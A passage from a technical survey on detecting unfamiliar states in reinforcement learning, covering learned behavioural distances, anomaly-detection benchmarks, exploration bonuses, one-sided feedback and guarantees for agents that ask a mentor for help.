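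The four-state example without transitions out of t1 and t2 has this problem, because every tabular member that starts from zero learns the same wrong distances. Neural networks with different random starting weights would probably differ more, but they may still make the same mistake. In the two-dimensional test by Liu and colleagues, an ensemble of classifiers gave confident predictions for points far from all the training data, because its members put those points on the same side of the boundary.

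A raw-input distance doesn't share these learned mistakes, so it can serve as a second alarm. The agent could ask for help if either the behavioural score or the raw distance exceeds its threshold. If each alarm is false on 5% of familiar states, the combined false-alarm rate is at most 10%. Setting each threshold to give a 2.5% false-alarm rate would keep the combined rate at or below 5%.

The benefit of using both alarms depends on whether they miss the same states. If the behavioural score misses 30% of unfamiliar states and the raw distance misses 40%, then 12% go undetected by both if their misses are independent, and 30% if the misses overlap as much as possible. Both could easily miss a red light, since it changes few pixels and the encoder may have no feature for its colour. The raw distance would be better at detecting a cracked lens or a night-time scene after training in daylight,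 though a threshold high enough to prevent false alarms from clouds would make it less sensitive to these changes too.

### Withholding a region of states

Withholding a whole region is a harder test than withholding a random sample. In a maze with ten rooms, for example, an engineer could remove one room, train the encoder on the other nine, and score states from the missing room. Repeating this for each room would show whether a good result was luck.

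The engineer must split the data before any training. The last recorded transition into the withheld room contains an image of that room as its next state, so it must be removed too. The engineer should also compute the reward scaling and choose the settings without using the withheld room. Held-out states from the other nine rooms can then be used to set a threshold with, say, 5% false alarms, and the test is how many states from the withheld room score below it.

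This count can be misleading for a behavioural distance, because states from a room with the same layout and rewards as a recorded one should score close to 0. The test therefore also needs true distances.

### Resetting a simulator to unseen states

With a simulator, an engineer can place the agent in a state that no record contains and observe its future. If the policy and the simulator are deterministic, the reward sequences then give the true on-policy distance, by the same discounted sum of absolute differences as for recorded states. A test would go like this:

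1. Choose unseen states, for example from runs of a different policy, and fix a threshold ε.
2. Reset the simulator to each one and run the behaviour policy for 1,000 steps, storing the rewards.
3. Compare each reward sequence with those that follow recorded states, and find the smallest true distance.
4. Count a miss whenever the true distance exceeds ε but the learned novelty score doesn't.

The test needs a modest amount of simulation, about 500,000 simulator steps for 500 unseen states. The recorded runs already contain the reward sequences for the recorded states, as long as enough of the run remains after each state. With 500 steps left and γ = 0.99, the missing rewards after the run ends have less than 1% of the total discount weight. The search should cover all the suitable recorded states, because leaving some out can make an unseen state look more novel than it is.

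If the test finds no misses among 300 independently chosen unfamiliar states, the true miss rate for states of that kind is below 1% with about 95% confidence. The result is weak evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar state. States with random joint angles may be physically impossible, and states from a slightly different policy may be too easy a test.

Random transitions make these distances harder to calculate. If rewards depend only on the state, MICo's distance can be estimated by averaging over independent runs from each state, but the Wasserstein version also requires finding the best way to match the possible outcomes. The original metric is even harder to calculate because it takes the worst case over actions, so it is practical only in small systems where a table can hold every state.

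Pavse and colleagues used a similar check for value estimates, running the target policy in the environment to obtain the true returns.

### The 2024 benchmark

Benchmarks for out-of-distribution detection in reinforcement learning usually change the environment after training and measure how soon a detector detects the change. Zollicoffer and colleagues, for example, added lava to a gridworld and made the cars invisible in the Atari game Freeway, and recorded 300 episodes in each altered environment. The invisible cars would be difficult for a novelty score to detect, because the image may look like an ordinary empty road.

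In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) distinguish sensory anomalies, which change what the agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment works. They argue that earlier benchmarks relied too heavily on noise that is independent from one step to the next. A smudge on a camera lens, by contrast, causes the same error repeatedly.

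In the scenarios used to test the detector DEXTER, noise is present from the start, and at a random moment it becomes correlated over time while its magnitude stays the same. The three noise levels reduce the agent's reward by about 1%, 25% and 50%. DEXTER summarises the last ten observations with statistics such as peaks and autocorrelations, then looks for unusual combinations. It was compared with PEDM, which uses an ensemble to predict the next state and measures the error, and with two statistical methods for detecting changes in a data stream.

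When the agent observed only the noise, DEXTER had an AUC of 0.89 for correlation between successive steps and 0.83 for correlation between every second step. PEDM scored 0.51 and 0.50, no better than guessing. DEXTER also had the highest AUC in 17 of 18 scenarios with noisy observations and 11 of 12 with noise in the environment's state. With a rule that adds up scores over time, DEXTER raised an alarm after 20 to 28 steps in the noise-only scenarios, while PEDM with the same rule took the full 200 steps.

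The results were different on older scenarios with altered actions, masses or forces. DEXTER generally did better on minor changes, but PEDM did better on severe ones. In the pole-balancing task, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00 on severe changes, and DEXTER between 0.55 and 0.71. A detector that predicts only the next step and one that looks at ten steps therefore each miss some changes that the other easily detects.

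### Matched times and clean twins

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) addresses a flaw in how such benchmarks count successes. A detector's score often drifts upwards during an episode even when nothing is wrong. If the anomaly starts a third of the way through, comparing later scores with earlier ones gives the detector credit for this drift.

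They instead compare each score after the anomaly with the score at the same step of a clean twin, a run with the same random seed and no anomaly. When they put false anomaly labels on clean runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect something under the older comparison. In an earlier study using the same benchmark, one detector's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 once the researchers matched the times.

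The main experiment covered six environments, with ten independently trained policies in each. Before testing any detector, Mittag and colleagues set each anomaly's severity by its effect on the recorded runs. Of 54 combinations of environment and anomaly, 39 passed their checks. The main comparison used the four anomalies that passed in every environment: random sensor noise, missing sensor readings, a sudden shift in the observations and a stuck actuator.

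The paper's own detector, ACTI, estimates how likely each transition is forwards and backwards in time. The table gives the average AUC and detection delay for the main comparison, and the AUC for a separate lunar-lander test that changed how far the state moved at each step.

| Detector | Average AUC | Delay in steps | AUC, altered lunar lander |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | 0.958 | 11.1 | 0.805 |
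| PEDM | 0.917 | 12.5 | 0.790 |
| Error of a single next-state predictor | 0.911 | 11.8 | 0.686 |
| DEXTER | 0.905 | 46.4 | 0.737 |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | 0.864 | 27.1 | 0.536 |
| Mahalanobis distance between states | 0.827 | 53.1 | 0.545 |

Comparing one prediction with the observed next state worked better than measuring disagreement among an ensemble's predictions. Ensemble disagreement, like a novelty score, doesn't use the observed next state. On the altered lunar lander, ensemble disagreement and the distance between states both performed close to chance. Distance between states did much better on some other tasks, with an average AUC of 0.959 for a simulated humanoid, so it could still be useful as a second alarm.

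Mittag and colleagues also tested a version of ACTI that used only the forward estimate, with the same calibration and smoothing. Its AUC did not differ significantly from ACTI's, and it raised the alarm about two steps sooner, so they recommend it over ACTI. Without this control, they would have credited the good results to the comparison between forward and backward time.

### Behavioural distances as detectors

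Neither benchmark paper tests a bisimulation distance. None of the 15 detectors in the 2026 study uses rewards, and the papers that propose behavioural distances mostly measure returns or the accuracy of value estimates. It is therefore unclear how well a bisimulation distance detects unfamiliar states.

A learned behavioural distance would be easy to add to an existing anomaly-detection benchmark, but some of the labels would be wrong for it. These benchmarks label random noise in a sensor as an anomaly even when the sensor has no bearing on reward, while a correct behavioural distance should ignore that noise. With a stuck actuator, the agent may pass through familiar states, but what happens after them has changed. A novelty score computed from the state alone can't detect this until the fault leads the agent to an unfamiliar state.

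The best detectors in the table also need the next state, so they can't help an agent that has to decide before acting. Withholding regions from the training data and measuring true distances with simulator resets would test a detector before the agent acts.

Such a test should include a raw-input distance and an encoder of the same size trained without the behavioural loss. If that encoder detected unfamiliar states equally well, the learned distance's performance would be due to the network's architecture or its other training objectives.

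## New transitions and requests for help as a source of correction

Withheld regions and simulator resets test a distance before the agent starts work. An agent that keeps recording transitions while it acts can also discover a mistake in the distance by visiting the affected state.

### One visit to a misplaced state

Suppose an agent with encoder B enters the unseen state u, which the encoder maps to the same point as s1 and t1, and records one step with a reward of −5. The target for the distance between u and s1 is now 5 + 0.9 · 0 = 5, but the learned distance is 0, so the mistake appears in the training loss for the first time. Further updates raise the distance to 9.5, then 13.55, and eventually to the correct value of 50.

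One record is enough here because u leads back to itself. If u led to another unseen state, the target would depend on that state's vector, and the agent would have to keep recording.

The agent also cannot learn from a new transition until it draws that transition from memory during training. In *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, the agent trains on batches of 256 transitions from a memory that holds up to 200,000. Once the memory is full, a given transition appears about once in 780 batches.

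After the visit, u is in the dataset and its novelty score is 0, this time correctly. The new transition also has a lasting benefit, because training on it pushes the encoder to represent whatever distinguishes u from s1. This may also move other unseen states with that feature away from the recorded ones. But the agent had to enter a state worth −50 to get this benefit, which is acceptable in a game that restarts.

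### A bonus based on the distance

*Task-Aware Exploration* presents TEB, which uses the behavioural distance to decide where to look for new transitions. Its encoder produces vectors with 50 coordinates. Its reward model learns to predict the discounted sum of the next few rewards, so a state just before a rare reward already differs from a state far from that reward. The model's noisy predictions replace the recorded rewards in the target.

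The noise keeps distances above zero, but perhaps only slightly, because its predicted standard deviation can fall to 0.0001. With the discount factor of 0.97 used for the robot tasks, noise that small produces an average distance of at most about 0.004, whereas a permanent reward gap of 1 produces a distance of 33.

To encourage exploration, TEB measures the distance Φ(s) from each state to an anchor, an artificial point made by averaging the rewards and predicted next vectors in a training batch. A step from s to s' then earns a bonus proportional to

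γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Moving from a distance of 2 to a distance of 5 gives a bonus of 0.97 · 5 − 2 = 2.85, and moving back gives 0.97 · 2 − 5 = −3.06, so the agent gains nothing by going back and forth. Along any route, the discounted bonuses add up to the discounted final value of Φ minus its starting value. A bonus of this form therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged if Φ is a fixed function of the state. The proof does not cover a Φ that also depends on the chosen action or an anchor that changes with every batch, and TEB has both.

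Distance from an average is also a rough measure of novelty. In the four-state example, two next vectors are at 0 and two are at 10, so their average is 5. A new state that leads to 5 would get the smallest possible contribution from this part of Φ, even though no recorded state leads there.

The bonus does not correct encoder B either. The encoder gives u and s1 the same vector, so the agent gets no larger bonus for reaching u than for reaching s1. However, TEB also adds random noise to the agent's actions, with a standard deviation that falls from 1.0 to 0.1 over 500,000 steps. This noise can take the agent into u regardless of which vector the encoder gives u.

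### What the exploration experiments found

The main experiments used six robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, with camera images, sparse rewards and three random seeds. The table compares TEB's best success rates with those of ICM, which rewards the agent for transitions it predicts badly, and RAP, an earlier method that learns a behavioural distance without an exploration bonus.

| Task | TEB | ICM | RAP |
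|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out of hole | 93.1% | 76.1% | 50.2% |
| Pick and place | 98.2% | 95.5% | 77.6% |
| Push back | 98.4% | 0.0% | 65.0% |
| Close box | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| Pull with stick | 87.8% | 71.5% | 62.7% |
| Push coffee mug | 91.7% | 87.0% | 79.1% |

The learned representation and the bonus each improved results in two of the three tasks used to test them separately, but not in closing the box, where most methods did well anyway.

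A second experiment measured how much of a maze an agent explored in 100,000 steps without reward. Over ten seeds, TEB covered 87% of one maze, compared with 71% for the next best method, but led by only 47% to 46% in a maze with a bottleneck. These results provide little evidence about learned behavioural distances, because the agent received its position directly and TEB did not train an encoder with the distance loss. With no rewards to compare, the bonus probably just favoured positions far from the average one.

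Neither experiment tracked whether visits corrected states that the distance had wrongly judged familiar.

### Inverse dynamics and a shrinking bonus

TEB's bonus resembles that of LIBERTY, which Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Efficient Potential-based Exploration in Reinforcement Learning using Inverse Dynamic Bisimulation Metric*. LIBERTY measures distance from the initial state instead of an average. It also adds to the behavioural distance the difference between the actions that an inverse dynamics model infers for the two transitions. This term is meant to stop the agent from collecting bonuses for changes it did not cause, such as the random movements of monsters in *Super Mario Bros*.

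The extra term helped when rewards were delayed. When rewards came only every 40 steps, LIBERTY scored 2,039 on the halfcheetah robot with the term and 1,231 without it. LIBERTY had the best score in nine of 12 delayed-reward tests. In TEB's experiments, however, measuring distance from the initial state worked less well on all three tasks than measuring it from the batch average.

In *Rethinking Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Effective Metric-Based Exploration Bonus*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that LIBERTY did badly in some harder settings. In gridworlds with randomly generated layouts, it scored 0.12 on a task with several rooms and 0 on one that required a key, but 0.93 in a maze with blocked doors.

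They also tested their own bonus, EME, with different encoders. With a bisimulation-based encoder, the bonus quickly fell close to zero because the representations of all states became more alike during training. This is a serious problem for correcting missed novelty, because an encoder that discards too much also removes the agent's incentive to find out what was discarded.

EME multiplies the distance between consecutive states by a factor that grows with the disagreement among several reward models. It scored between 0.65 and 0.95 on all six gridworld tests. But if the encoder puts two consecutive states at distance 0, the product is 0 regardless of the disagreement. Adding the disagreement to the distance instead would avoid this.

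### Why missed novelty persists

An agent that asks for help only when its novelty score is high gets much weaker correction than one that explores, because it consults the mentor only in states that are already far from the records under its learned distance. With encoder B, the agent never asks for help in u. If its encoder is frozen, or if it cannot observe rewards after deployment, it will handle u as badly on later visits as on the first.

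An agent that observes rewards and keeps training can correct the distance after one visit to a situation it misjudged, but by then it has already acted without asking for help. A car that mistakes an icy bend for a dry one may crash the first time.

This is a case of one-sided feedback, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied in 1992 as the apple tasting problem. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) describes a learner in a packing plant that looks at each apple and decides whether to taste it. Tasting shows whether the apple is rotten, but the learner finds out nothing about the apples it doesn't taste. For an agent with a novelty score, asking for help corresponds to tasting. The mentor's answers can show that a question was unnecessary, but never that the agent should have asked about a state it passed over. The agent could therefore be right nearly every time it asks and still miss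 most unfamiliar states.

Learning is still possible with one-sided feedback. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a class of rules learnable if the learner's expected number of mistakes, beyond those of the best rule in the class, grows more slowly than the number of items. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that the learner need not choose at random if the class is learnable in the easiest standard setting with full feedback. But the learner must choose what to taste partly to learn, which a fixed threshold on the novelty score does not do. The class must also contain the right rule. No rule can separate states that share a vector, so the mentor's answers must change the encoder as well as the threshold.

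An agent that adds every visited state to its dataset can also drift far from its original data without asking for help, even if its distances are correct. Suppose it asks for help when the nearest record is more than 2 away, and each new state is 1.5 further from the original data than the last. The previous state is always in the dataset and only 1.5 away, so the agent never asks. After 20 steps it is 30 away from anything in its original data. Comparing new states only with the original records and states the mentor has checked would prevent this.

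### Auditing states that look familiar

The agent can also ask for help at random in states with a low novelty score. Suppose 2% of the states it visits are novel and the score misses half of them. If the agent asks for help in 5% of the states that the score doesn't flag, it will ask about a missed state once in every 2,000 states visited, on average (0.02 · 0.5 · 0.05 = 0.0005).

Those 2,000 states include 40 novel ones, and the score flags 20 of them. If it raises no false alarms, 1,980 states remain unflagged. The agent audits about 99 of these and finds one of the 20 novel states that the score missed, but it acts alone in the other 19. The audits therefore prevent little harm directly.

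Audits are more useful for measuring the miss rate. After 100,000 states, about 4,950 audits would have found around 50 missed states, for an estimated total of about 1,000, with a standard error of roughly 140. This estimate is valid even if the learned distance is wrong, provided the mentor can recognise a novel state.

Audits also provide training examples for states that recur. The chance of auditing a particular kind of state at least once is about 51% after 14 visits and 95% after 59. If a state is disastrous on the first visit, the chance of auditing that visit is only 5%.

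An engineer can choose which states to check first when they are already stored, but an agent at work has to deal with states as they arrive. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose. It selects items from a known collection but still gets no feedback on those it predicts to be in one of the two classes.

### A guarantee for agents that ask for help

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that an agent can become safe and largely self-sufficient under one-sided feedback. At each step, the agent sees an input x and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows the action they would take. The payoff μ(x,a) is the probability that action a avoids catastrophe at that step, and the product of the payoffs across all steps is the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe. The agent never observes these payoffs.

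The proof relies on an assumption called local generalisation. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in x. For some constant L and all inputs x and x',

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x'))| ≤ L · ‖x − x'‖

Copying the mentor's action from a nearby input changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe only slightly. If L = 0.1 and the input is 0.2 away, the change is at most 0.02.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so an answer in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. With 10,000 sections, a million steps, 1,000 questions and L = 1, a wrong action has at most a 0.00005 chance of causing catastrophe, and a 0.000025 chance on average. The agent must guess in at least 90% of sections and is wrong about half the time there, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is only about 1 in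 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. In general, if the share of steps on which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 1.

The positive result adds the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting. The algorithm combines two kinds of question:

1. It asks at random with a fixed probability and uses the answers to give more weight to candidate policies that agree with the mentor.
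2. It also asks when the current input is too far from every input where the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

The random requests for help limit how often the agent errs, and the distance test limits the harm from each mistake. As the number of steps T grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero.

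The number of dimensions n has a large effect on how soon this happens. The random-question probability in the theorem is T^(−1/(4n+2)), and the distance threshold is T^(−2/(2n+1)). For a million steps, this gives:

| Dimensions | Steps with a random question | Distance threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 72% | 0.27 |
| 50 | 93% | 0.76 |

With vectors as long as TEB's, the agent would ask for help almost all the time. Other settings would change how often it asks, and real data may vary in far fewer than 50 dimensions, but the theorem is far from a practical method for camera images.

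Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to environments where actions affect later states and some mistakes are permanent. To illustrate why the agent needs a mentor, they describe a choice between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without a mentor, the agent can learn which is which only by trying one, and it cannot then reverse the choice. Their algorithm's average reward per step approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the bound on the average gap in reward takes 16 times as many steps in one dimension and about 5 · 10^30 times as many in 50 dimensions.

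### Whether a learned distance can meet the requirement

Both guarantees assume a valid distance. The 2024 paper describes its algorithm as agnostic to how inputs are represented, because it needs only the distance to the nearest suitable input, and an out-of-distribution detector could supply that distance. But the proof applies only if local generalisation holds for the distance the agent actually computes.

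Encoder B fails this requirement. Suppose the mentor would brake in u but drive on in s1, and driving on in u would certainly cause a crash. Copying the action from s1 then gives a loss of 1, but the learned distance between u and s1 is 0, so no value of L satisfies the inequality.

The guarantee can tolerate some error in the learned distance. If the learned distance is always at least half as large as some valid distance, the same guarantee holds with 2L in place of L. A fixed shortfall is more damaging. In one dimension with a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the algorithm makes about 100 mistakes and loses at most 0.0001 · L on each, or 0.01 · L in total. If the learned distance can be 0.1 too short, the total rises to about 10 · L, and it keeps growing with the number of steps T because the number of mistakes grows.

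Whether local generalisation holds also depends on the choice of behavioural distance. When the payoff is reward, even an exact on-policy distance violates local generalisation in the looping system, because it treats two states that need different actions as identical. LIBERTY's extra term would separate these states if the mentor acts differently in them. The original bisimulation metric also separates them, and its 2ε limit on the loss from copying an optimal action has the same form as local generalisation.

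The agent cannot tell from its original data whether a learned distance meets the requirement in unseen states, but it can get some of the missing evidence by asking the mentor for help at random. If the mentor acts differently in two states that the encoder puts at the same point, either both actions are acceptable or the distance is wrong, and the agent can ask which. However, random questions only let the agent estimate how often the distance fails, and the theorem applies only if the distance meets the requirement for every pair of inputs. If the distance is wrong in 0.1% of the states the agent visits, about 1,000 of a million steps fall outside the guarantee.

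Retraining the encoder on the mentor's answers may reduce that share, but it also changes which states count as close. Both papers assume that the distance stays fixed while the agent learns, so their guarantees may not hold for an agent that keeps correcting its distance.
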